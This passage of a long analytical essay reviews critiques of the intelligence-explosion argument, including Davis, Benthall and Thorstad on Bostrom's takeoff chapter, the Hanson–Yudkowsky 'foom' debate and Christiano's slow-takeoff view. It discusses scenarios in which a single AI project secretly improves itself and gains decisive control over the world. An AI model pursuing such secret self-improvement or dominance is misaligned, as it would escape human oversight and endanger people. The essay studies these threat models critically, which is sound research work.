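The LessWrong reader thought the section on bottlenecks was the only valid argument in Chollet's essay and called it "basically Robin Hanson's". Chollet and Hanson agree that improvement will spread across a whole economy, but Hanson expected AI to make that economy grow far faster. Yudkowsky said that even Hanson would have a "coughing fit" at the idea that progress in every system is roughly linear.

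### Chollet after 2017

Chollet doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to Yudkowsky. Before Yudkowsky responded, Chollet complained on Twitter that he was getting only "braindead arguments and insults". In the 2019 interview, he spent about 25 minutes on the subject and repeated his points about brains in jars, exceptional people and linear scientific progress without mentioning Yudkowsky. He attributed much of the hostility to a "belief system" that had become part of people's identity. That may describe some of his critics, but it doesn't answer the arguments about chimpanzees or Go. He also said he was only questioning a dominant narrative, not trying to prove anything, which is a much smaller claim than the one in the essay's original title.

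More recently, Chollet has been trying to build AI that improves itself in a limited way. As The Decoder described his approach in 2025, the system finds new abstractions as it solves problems and adds them to a library for use on later problems. His laboratory, Ndea, hopes to speed up scientific progress with such systems. The project is consistent with his view that self-improvement is real but runs into bottlenecks. It is harder to reconcile with his 2017 claim that "better brains" would not qualitatively change the loop by which civilization improves itself.

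## Which critics took on Bostrom's own text?

Chollet did not name Bostrom in any passage that Yudkowsky quoted. Ernest Davis, Sebastian Benthall and David Thorstad all criticized *Superintelligence* by name and discussed the equations in its chapter on takeoff. They came closer than the popular critics had to challenging premises that Bostrom's argument needs. But they also overlooked things he had written, in one case a note attached to the sentence being criticized.

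### Davis on intelligence as a single number

Soon after the book came out, Davis, the computer scientist who imagined the mediocre scientist of 1910, reviewed it in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015. He called the book's first three chapters the best survey of the subject he had seen, then listed what he considered serious flaws in the rest. According to Davis, Bostrom expects a machine of human intelligence to become immensely more intelligent "probably within a few years, quite possibly within hours or minutes", which fairly describes Bostrom's moderate and fast takeoffs.

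Davis's main objection to the takeoff argument is that it treats intelligence as a single quantity. He anticipated the reply that this was only a simplification, and wrote that without the simplification the case for a quick takeoff becomes much weaker. Processing speed and brain size are single quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay that restates Bostrom's argument as a list of premises, also identifies the treatment of intelligence as the argument's biggest problem.

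Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (February 2015). He called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions he had seen, but complained that it attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. This complaint is justified where Davis wrote that Bostrom thinks achieving intelligence is "more or less easy", since Bostrom says nothing of the kind. Bensinger's objection that Bostrom never calls intelligence infinite is unjustified, because Davis had written "potentially infinite" and explained in a footnote that he meant a quantity limited only by the size of the universe and similar constraints.

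On the main objection, Bensinger pointed out that Bostrom had called a single dimension "not essential" in a note. He then offered a version of the argument, taken from Chalmers, that doesn't mention intelligence: if systems with more programming ability can build systems with still more of it, and other reasoning abilities rise along with programming, all these abilities will grow together. MIRI's reply lists five questions that this version leaves open. One, which Bensinger didn't answer, is whether the other abilities would keep up or "lag far behind".

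His question matters because of how abilities combine. Suppose that improving AI takes both programming and good judgment about which experiments to run, and that programming ability doubles every month while judgment doubles every two years. After a year, programming is 4,096 times as good and judgment 1.4 times as good. Research speeds up enormously if programming can make up for poor judgment, but goes only 1.4 times as fast if every project needs both in fixed proportions. These cases look the same in a model with one number for intelligence, so Davis was right that the simplification affects the speed of the takeoff.

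*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post by a reader with little connection to MIRI, conceded most of this. The writer found no significant misrepresentation in the review and thought Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger if it had treated intelligence as having several dimensions. The writer still expected a fast takeoff unless every ability relevant to self-improvement hit a roadblock. This assumes that the abilities can replace one another, since otherwise a roadblock in one would be enough to prevent a fast takeoff.

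Davis also argued that faster hardware doesn't make a machine more capable, because a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if people are willing to wait. Bensinger replied that saving time is the advantage that worried Bostrom, and imagined a community of AI scientists working a million times as fast as people. Bostrom had said only that such a speedup is physically possible. Bensinger conceded in a footnote that a slow step, such as building a particle accelerator, could matter more than speed of thought.

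Davis's argument from evolution was better. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small change in the brain brought humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis answered that much larger increases in brain size, earlier in evolution, had brought no such gain, so a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Bensinger replied that the advantages Bostrom lists, such as copying a mind or running it at electronic speed, are larger than any difference among mammals and would be hard for evolution to produce, so we can learn little from their absence in nature. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an estimate of what machines could do instead of evidence about brains.

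Davis disputed one of Bostrom's most confident claims. Bostrom wrote in a caption that it will "almost certainly" take longer to build a machine as clever as a village idiot than to make that machine much cleverer than any human. Davis objected that researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking everyone does. Bensinger answered that since random mixing of genes can produce an Einstein, engineers should be able to do much more. Neither man had evidence about how long it would take to improve the machine from village idiot to superhuman.

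But Davis never mentioned recalcitrance, and he addressed only hardware among Bostrom's five reasons for expecting it to be low. He spent most of his remaining pages arguing that a machine could easily learn human morality and that engineers could fit it with an off switch. Those are objections to Bostrom's view of how hard AI is to control, and they would matter just as much however long the takeoff lasted.

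### Benthall's linear case

Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, focused on recalcitrance in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. His subtitle describes the paper as a refutation of Bostrom's argument. He restates that argument as numbered propositions, provisionally accepts several, and adopts Bostrom's equation as useful even though it has no units.

Bostrom had shown that growth is exponential if recalcitrance is constant and a machine's effort rises in step with its intelligence. Benthall lets recalcitrance rise in step with intelligence too:

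dI/dt = (pI + q) ÷ (rI + s)

On the top line, pI is the machine's own effort and q is the effort that people contribute. On the bottom line, s is the part of recalcitrance that stays fixed and r measures how quickly the rest grows. All four numbers are positive. Dividing both lines by I gives

dI/dt = (p + q/I) ÷ (r + s/I)

As I becomes large, q/I and s/I shrink towards zero, and the rate of growth settles at p/r. Intelligence then rises by the same amount each year, which is linear growth.

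The table compares the two cases when p, q and r are all 1. In both, recalcitrance starts at 10 and the machine's intelligence starts at 1.

| Intelligence | Units gained per year if recalcitrance stays at 10 | Units gained per year if recalcitrance rises with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 100.1 | 0.99 |

Growing a thousandfold takes 62 years in the middle column and 1,049 in the last. Benthall adds that the rate always approaches its limit from below. This is a small mistake, because the rate falls towards the limit if people contribute enough effort at the start. Growth still ends up linear in that case.

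He concluded that there would be "no intelligence explosion" in this case. That doesn't quite follow, because Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, not by the shape of the curve. A machine that starts at human level and gains one human's worth of intelligence every day grows linearly, but it passes a thousand humans' worth in under three years, which is a moderate takeoff. Linear growth rules out a moderate takeoff only if it is also slow, and the equation doesn't determine the speed without units.

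Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance *increasing* in intelligence". Bostrom wrote on page 66 that people often make the easiest improvements first, "leading to diminishing returns (increasing recalcitrance) as low-hanging fruits are depleted". Benthall uses the same image of low-hanging fruit to explain what he says Bostrom left out. On page 69, Bostrom wrote that recalcitrance "may rise again" after the first brain emulation. On page 73, he claimed that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance were "moderately increasing", as long as effort grew quickly enough. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, had also noted the point about easy gains.

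Bostrom did leave rising recalcitrance out of his equations, which cover only the constant and falling cases. Benthall's algebra adds the rising case and shows how much of a rise "moderately" can allow. Once recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine's growing effort no longer speeds up its progress.

### What a predictor can do alone

To find out how recalcitrance would behave, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considers part of every kind of intelligence. His ideal predictor follows Bayes's rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new data. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times. A fair coin does that one time in eight and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the probability that the coin is two-headed is now 8/9. No reprogramming can get a better answer from those three flips, so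 the predictor needs more data to improve.

Benthall lists four ways to predict better:

- Calculate more accurately. The limit is a perfect calculation.
- Calculate faster. The hardware sets the limit.
- Start from better assumptions. Benthall says an agent can't do this intelligently, because anything it learns counts as data.
- Get more informative data. Benthall sets no limit, and gives the recalcitrance as unknown.

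Benthall calls recalcitrance infinite at the limit in the first two cases and infinite throughout in the third. Infinite difficulty at a limit doesn't show how far away the limit is. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most real problems, so an AI that starts with crude approximations could improve a great deal before it reached perfection. The third case is true mainly because of how he defines his terms. If an AI tried a hundred learning methods and kept the one that predicted best, he would classify the improvement as learning from data, but the AI would still have improved its own learning.

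His argument also applies only to an agent that gets no new data or hardware. Bostrom's machine reads the internet, and its owners buy more computers once it shows promise. Benthall acknowledges that these possibilities depend on the machine's surroundings and that nobody can judge them without a model of those surroundings. He suggests that the cost of finding new data and hardware would rise, but offers no evidence. He calls his case "not a decisive argument", which is much weaker than his subtitle, and recommends that people who worry about AI turn to policy on who can store and use data.

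### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Seven years after Benthall, Thorstad published the most detailed criticism of Bostrom's takeoff chapter. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, May 2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity.

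**The claim is extraordinary.** Decades of exponential or hyperbolic growth are rare, so Thorstad gives them a low probability until someone produces strong evidence. Bostrom had conceded something similar, writing that the "base rate" for such a fast transition is zero. But the claim looks less unusual beside Hanson's estimates, which Bostrom also cites, that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of that size would make it double about every two weeks. Bostrom said he placed little weight on this pattern.

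Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines wouldn't prevent it.

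If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. Mines, factories and power plants can be similar bottlenecks for hardware. This is a more precise form of Chollet's argument and of the problem with Davis's single number.

Thorstad notes two physical limits on chips: the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes chips overheat.

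**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Across several fields, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance.

These are reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, and Bostrom agreed that it would. The dispute is over how far machines get before it does. Thorstad grants that rising difficulty "may not pose a severe threat" to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He also mentions that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. He treats this as a concession by the modelers, but doesn't explain why growth still explodes in the models or where he thinks they go wrong.

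### How Thorstad sorted Bostrom's reasons

Thorstad then went through the five reasons Bostrom gave for expecting low recalcitrance. He accepted three as plausible descriptions of progress: improving the first brain emulations, giving a machine more knowledge, and giving it more hardware. He denied that any of them would last long enough to cause an explosion. On knowledge, he pointed out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which "has only taken us so far".

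That last reply misses part of Bostrom's scenario. No single person has read the whole library, and Bostrom imagined one mind that had mastered all of it and also thought much faster than a human. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion had already raised a better objection in 2014, noting that the gains from reading the library are "one-off events" because reading it twice doesn't help. This adds to Grace's point that developers would use up such gains before reaching human level.

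Thorstad said that the other two reasons, a single missing insight and a shift to general reasoning, restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. He is right that Bostrom gave no evidence that either was likely. Bostrom had introduced them as things that could happen "in some situations". But Thorstad misdescribed the shift to general reasoning as machines applying that reasoning to themselves and so improving rapidly. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls suddenly when general reasoning overtakes the specialized methods, without any self-improvement.

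The reading group had again been more exact. One participant observed that this example and Bostrom's warning about village idiots explain how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but don't show that recalcitrance would be low. The same person added that anyone could imagine a single missing insight in any project, and that such insights rarely matter on a large scale. Another concluded that the chapter's case for a fast takeoff was weak, so everything depended on an enormous rise in optimization power. That commenter wanted to know how large the rise would be and where crossover would occur, and found Bostrom's arguments too qualitative to settle either question.

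Thorstad hardly discusses optimization power. In a footnote he says that, to the best of his knowledge, he covers every detailed suggestion Bostrom made about low recalcitrance and high optimization power. But he doesn't examine Bostrom's prediction that money and researchers would pour into a promising project before crossover, and he mentions the machine's own effort only as an assumption of the model. This gap is serious because Bostrom was more confident about rising effort than about falling recalcitrance.

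### Eighteen times the effort

The most damaging criticism in Thorstad's paper is of Bostrom's 18-month example, which depends on the assumption that people apply roughly constant effort before crossover.

Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. On average, each doubling took about 15 percent more effort than the one before. Moore's law held for four decades because companies kept hiring more researchers and spending more. It therefore doesn't show what constant effort can achieve, and the assumption behind Bostrom's example fails.

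Thorstad went further and concluded that hardware recalcitrance has been rising, so Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth. That conclusion depends on what counts as one unit of intelligence.

| If one unit of intelligence is | Effort per unit between 1971 and 2014 | Growth after crossover |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of transistors | Fell more than 100,000-fold | Hyperbolic |
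| One doubling of the number of transistors | Rose 18-fold | Slower than linear in the end |

The first row is consistent with an eighteenfold rise in effort because the last doubling of the period added about two million times as many transistors as the first. With transistors as the unit, correcting Bostrom's example for the extra effort only moves the point at which intelligence reaches infinity from 18 months after crossover to about 23. Growth can therefore stay hyperbolic while good ideas become harder to find, in the sense that Bloom and colleagues measured. Thorstad's conclusion needs the second row, so it depends on his fifth reason for doubt, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

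Thorstad also missed Bostrom's reply, which is in a note to the sentence about Moore's law in the passage Thorstad quotes. Bostrom concedes that inputs rose, but answers that if software advances are included, a doubling of performance per unit of input every 18 months "may be more historically plausible".

Bostrom's answer can be roughly checked. Transistor counts doubled every two years and research effort doubled about every ten, so transistors per unit of effort doubled about every 30 months. To bring that down to 18 months, better software would have had to double performance about every four years, after allowing for growth in the number of programmers. Progress in chess programs makes that believable, but Bostrom gave no figures, so critics can fairly call his note thin. Thorstad should still have told his readers that Bostrom had anticipated the objection.

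Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only". He claimed only that the feedback loop after crossover would make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. Refuting the example therefore doesn't refute the chapter, but it removes the chapter's only calculation that produces a takeoff of a definite length, leaving a qualitative argument about rising effort.

### "Likely" and "highly likely"

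Thorstad's phrase "highly likely" overstates Bostrom's claim. On page 65, Bostrom wrote that a takeoff "will likely be explosive" if and when it occurs, and at the end of the chapter that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" than a slow one. The phrase "most likely", which Thorstad uses later in his paper, is closer to Bostrom's claim.

A few good reasons for doubt are enough to undermine a claim that something is highly likely, but they don't show that a slow takeoff, or none, is more probable than a fast or moderate one. Thorstad does believe this, since he calls the singularity hypothesis improbable and says its falsity should be uncontroversial. But much of his argument is about who has the burden of proof, and it supports the weaker conclusion that Bostrom hasn't made his case.

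### How much growth does the danger require?

The hypothesis Thorstad attacks requires growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He took this standard from the hypothesis's defenders. Two of them set it at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence, and Chalmers required a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The standard is also fair to Bostrom, whose takeoff ends only when a machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

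People could be in danger well before that. Bensinger had argued to Davis that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and that an AI could have the same kind of advantage over people. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', which is less than one order of magnitude. Brain size isn't a measure of intelligence, but the comparison shows that a phrase like "orders of magnitude" means little without a scale.

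Thorstad considered arguments that need less growth, such as one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI systems gain power through hacking, money and social influence. He welcomed them but thought they had more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rival projects and governments have time to react. Weaker systems may also be unable to destroy humanity, and he noted that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. These are serious difficulties for these arguments, but they don't show that people would be safe from an AI that became, say, ten times as capable as its makers in a year and then stopped improving.

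### Linear performance

Thorstad's case depends more on his fifth reason than on the others, because his conclusion about chips rests on it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, Thorstad adds, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He challenges believers in an intelligence explosion to name a sense of "intelligence" in which that is true.

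Yudkowsky had discussed the same pattern in chess in 2013 and answered it with evidence from better chess programs and the size of human brains. Thorstad cites Yudkowsky's report twice, once as an example of research on the singularity and once for the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. He doesn't mention it where he discusses performance, so he leaves Yudkowsky's replies unanswered.

The measurements also depend on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale used for chess and Go, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad said nobody had supplied a plausible measure that grows exponentially. The odds of winning do, but it is hard to say why they would measure intelligence better than the rating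 does. Weather forecasting has a different problem, which is that small measurement errors grow exponentially, so each extra day of accuracy would be hard to gain however intelligent the forecaster was.

Bostrom's example contains a partial answer to the challenge. He says that a system whose capacity has grown a thousandfold has obtained "speed superintelligence", his term for a mind that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Speed rises roughly in line with hardware if the program can use the extra hardware, so a machine that starts at human level could then do a thousand times as much thinking per day without being any cleverer. Thorstad doesn't discuss speed superintelligence, but Davis did, objecting that speed only saves time. Whether Bostrom's example holds up therefore depends on how much research would speed up if only the thinking were faster.

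### A reply to the philosophers

*Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, answers recent philosophical criticism of the singularity hypothesis. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that is easier to defend, and says the weak version is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety. This responds directly to a standard like Thorstad's. The paper also defends the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model.

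One reader of Kirk-Giannini's announcement objected to the assumption that doubling effective computing power amounts to doubling the number of AI researchers, because a model needs exponentially more computing power to become steadily more accurate. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of an AI would work on different tasks in parallel, so the accuracy of one model on one task was the wrong comparison. He imagined copying a talented engineer. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. The reader thought a few copies would help, but that a company staffed entirely by copies would share all the engineer's blind spots.

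A reader also checked the draft's numbers. The model uses an estimate of how many times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If AI does the research and the number of AI researchers rises in line with efficiency, progress speeds up when this figure is above 1 and slows down when it is below. For programs that solve linear programming problems, a standard kind of optimization, the draft gave 1.51 with a 90 percent range of 0.082 to 2.42. The reader found that the original source gave a central estimate of 1.077 and a lower bound of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini accepted that the draft contained errors and said he had meant to use a simpler estimate from the same source, 1.66. The corrected range still includes values above and below 1.

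## What happened when the two sides debated at length?

After a reader checked the numbers in Kirk-Giannini's draft, he replied and corrected it. Few other critics or defenders of the intelligence explosion had an exchange like that, since most published once and moved on. A handful kept answering each other, some for years, so we can see what each conceded and what each merely repeated. These exchanges also help test whether the closest criticism came from people in or near the AI safety community.

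### Chalmers and McDermott

Chalmers arranged his 2010 argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. It goes from human-level AI to AI somewhat beyond it, and then to AI as far above the cleverest people as they are above a mouse. Chalmers counted seven wholehearted skeptics among the 26 commentators and thought only three of them, including the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had engaged with his premises in detail.

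According to Chalmers, McDermott (2012) objected in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* that the total of exponentially shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required each machine to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but doesn't show that real machines would keep making such gains. McDermott also argued that no method of building AI can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that he had relied on extendible methods only for the single step from human-level AI to slightly better AI, which needs only a small extension.

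McDermott (2012) turned his second objection into a theorem. He stated informally that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, replied that McDermott's standard was too strict. He required each improved program to quickly solve every problem in a very hard class, whereas an intelligence explosion needs only programs that vastly outperform people. One of the two reported sending this rebuttal to McDermott, who agreed with it. Outright concessions are rare in the dispute, but this one covered only McDermott's theorem, not his complaint that Chalmers never showed that existing methods could be extended far enough.

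Chalmers also made a concession. He had argued that people could probably create intelligence because evolution had done so. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, warned of a selection effect, because even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, whoever lives there will find that it evolved. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, doubted that anyone could reproduce the complexity of evolution. Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role. The objections came from two writers sympathetic to the singularity and one skeptic, and they changed only the part of his case about reaching human-level AI.

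Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. A teacher in one of his Berkeley audiences came closer, asking whether Good's argument would also prove that a "superteacher" could train even better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers granted that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. He thought a defender could argue that designing AI is different, but he didn't make that argument himself. Thorstad later attacked the thesis directly. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Chalmers's evidence supports the thesis at particular times, while an explosion would require it to hold throughout.

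### Hanson's case against a runaway project

Robin Hanson also commented on Chalmers's article, but he had already been arguing with Yudkowsky for years. They debated on their shared blog in 2008 and held a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and Yudkowsky's report on returns. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very rapidly improves its own abilities.

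Hanson accepted that machines might make the world economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to keep the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. He understood better than almost anyone what such tools would look like, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders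 and users.

Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. For example, leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson put many of Yudkowsky's suggestions on his list. But he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, the factor on which Yudkowsky's case depended, and he didn't see why AI would have more of this advantage than a team of people with good tools.

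Yudkowsky thought a graph of past economic growth was the wrong guide to how fast a self-improving AI would advance, because the AI would also redesign the process that improves it. In both natural selection and human science, that process stays almost unchanged while its products get better. Cats don't redesign the natural selection that produced them, and the people who invented science still think with the kind of brain that the first farmers had.

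Hanson derived predictions from this theory. If Yudkowsky was right, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and much smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson compared these predictions with five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, and found that perhaps two matched the theory's middle rank and none matched its top rank. The three jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry looked about equal in size. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers. The fossil record is poor, as Hanson said, so this is weak evidence, but he did test the theory Yudkowsky had proposed.

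### A week or two years?

Late in the 2008 debate, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's claim as one AI growing from unimportance to world domination in roughly a week. He guessed that this would require more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or about sixty doublings, which works out to one every 2.8 hours.

Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it could build molecular machinery, and more growth after that. The next day he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. If those two to six orders of magnitude took two years, the AI's ability would double every five weeks to three and a half months. That is still extremely fast, but Bostrom would call it a moderate takeoff.

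Hanson saw at once that the longer period mattered. If people noticed the AI after one year, he wrote, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". The longer period made Yudkowsky's claim about speed easier to defend, but it also meant the project would have to keep its discoveries from rivals for longer.

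Hanson didn't adopt the correction. He still attributed "a few weeks" to Yudkowsky in 2011, and in 2013 he gave a weekend as an example. Yudkowsky was partly to blame, because he had argued that a week is a long time for a computer. But Hanson knew the argument didn't require that speed, and repeating these short timescales made it look weaker than it was.

The two also disagreed about how much human thinking could be improved. Yudkowsky said that people waste so much thought on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting these flaws could speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he might notice that a car's bumper was too heavy and still have no idea how to make a car. His reply identifies a step missing from Yudkowsky's argument, because a visible flaw is evidence that a better design is possible but not that anyone can find it quickly.

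### The live debate

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky's side beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson's afterwards. Twenty fewer people took a side in the second vote, and Hanson told the audience that they should be undecided.

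By then, the dispute had narrowed to whether there were still undiscovered insights into the general design of minds powerful enough to give a single team a decisive lead. Yudkowsky thought there were, partly because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests that intelligence has a few major components. Hanson replied that the same pattern could arise if people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, or if abilities help one another. Yudkowsky also pointed to humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees. Hanson attributed that dominance to culture, which brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it.

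Hanson also pointed out that most of the value of innovation has historically come from many small advances, and that older AI researchers usually recognized new designs as rearrangements of old ones. He concluded that superintelligence would get its abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power. Yudkowsky said he didn't see intelligence as divided so finely, and compared it to a body with one heart instead of a hundred small ones. He admitted that his argument from cognitive science was hard to convey to someone else.

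In 2013, Hanson granted that AI's ability to redesign minds would be a new factor in growth and could matter. But he wrote that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had jumped suddenly and stayed high only three times. He later made the same case in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with AI Impacts, a forecasting project that Katja Grace helped to found. He said that innovation is rarely "lumpy", and that citations to academic papers show no big lumps of progress in any field.

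Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his mind about the outcome, but the debate led Yudkowsky to develop his argument. Hanson had complained in 2008 that he didn't understand how the brains of humans and chimpanzees showed that returns weren't diminishing, and Yudkowsky explained this much more fully in his 2013 report.

### Hanson and Grace on Bostrom

Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2014 and found the same problem he had seen in Yudkowsky's view. He defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks and compared a mind to a large library of software modules. He argued that a project would have to improve thousands of modules to become a much better innovator in general. He asked how one small project could do this faster than the rest of the world, which was already trying as hard as it could.

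His question is about relative growth. Suppose a project starts with one-thousandth of the research capacity of everyone else combined.

| Project's capacity doubles every | Everyone else's doubles every | Project matches everyone else after |
|---|---|---|
| Month | Month | Never |
| Month | 2 months | 20 months |
| Month | Year | 11 months |
| Month | 15 years | 10 months |

In the first row, research capacity explodes but no project gets ahead. This would happen if better software sped up further software improvement as much outside a project as inside it. Bostrom's equation describes how fast one system improves and doesn't include its rivals, so it can't rule out this case.

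Bostrom argued for a single winner by pointing out that countries had acquired nuclear weapons and rockets years or decades apart. If AI projects were similarly spread out, the leader could finish a quick takeoff before the next project began its own. This assumes that rivals can't use the leader's discoveries, which Hanson disputed. But Hanson overstated his case when he wrote that Bostrom gave no argument for expecting a foom. He again described the claim in terms of weeks, though Bostrom's conclusion also covers takeoffs lasting years.

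Hanson's one concession in the review was that he could imagine a sudden gain from whole brain emulation, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. Bostrom gave a similar reason for expecting recalcitrance to fall after the first success.

In her reading group's discussions that autumn, Grace accepted that interest in a promising AI would bring more people and money. She objected that projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the whole world in producing what they need. She added that she wasn't calling Bostrom's conclusion false, only his case for it insufficient.

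She argued that the easy gains would run out early. If a machine can read very fast, she asked, why wouldn't it have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read well? One of those who replied suggested that a weaker AI might not be able to read at all, but admitted that this only raised the question of why the ability would appear so suddenly.

Another participant gave a better answer, arguing that if the machine already has all that knowledge and hardware, and only its reasoning is below human level, it will be superhuman overall as soon as its reasoning catches up. This preserves Bostrom's conclusion that machines won't stay at human level for long. But it also means a machine with weaker reasoning would already be very powerful, so people would see large effects earlier. Christiano based his case for a gradual takeoff on a similar idea.

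### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over Hanson's side of the argument in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that it needed a new defender because Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, and machine learning had since advanced much faster than brain copying. Christiano still argued for gradual progress, but without expecting brain copies to come first.

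Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build slightly worse AI before anyone built incredibly intelligent AI. That earlier AI would already transform the economy and the military. No project would go from an ordinary world to total control, because its rivals would have powerful AI too.

Christiano made a prediction that people could check, which was that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in modern times. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore much faster than Bostrom's, which lasts decades or centuries. If growth went from 19 percent to 100 percent within a few years, Bostrom would probably call the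 takeoff moderate. Christiano still expected explosive growth, but without the sudden leap that Yudkowsky predicted.

The hominid argument was the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees are only slightly worse versions of humans, yet they have had far less effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness, and that abilities a process isn't selecting for can change very suddenly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly.

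He added that the more plausible this explanation was beforehand, the weaker the gap between chimpanzees and humans is as evidence about intelligence. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to the view that intelligence inherently comes in jumps, which would make the gap certain. If intelligence improves smoothly instead, they think there is a 50 percent chance that the gap would appear anyway because evolution selected for different things. By Bayes's rule, seeing the gap raises their 20 percent only to 33 percent. If they gave Christiano's explanation a 5 percent chance instead of 50, their 20 percent would rise to 83 percent.

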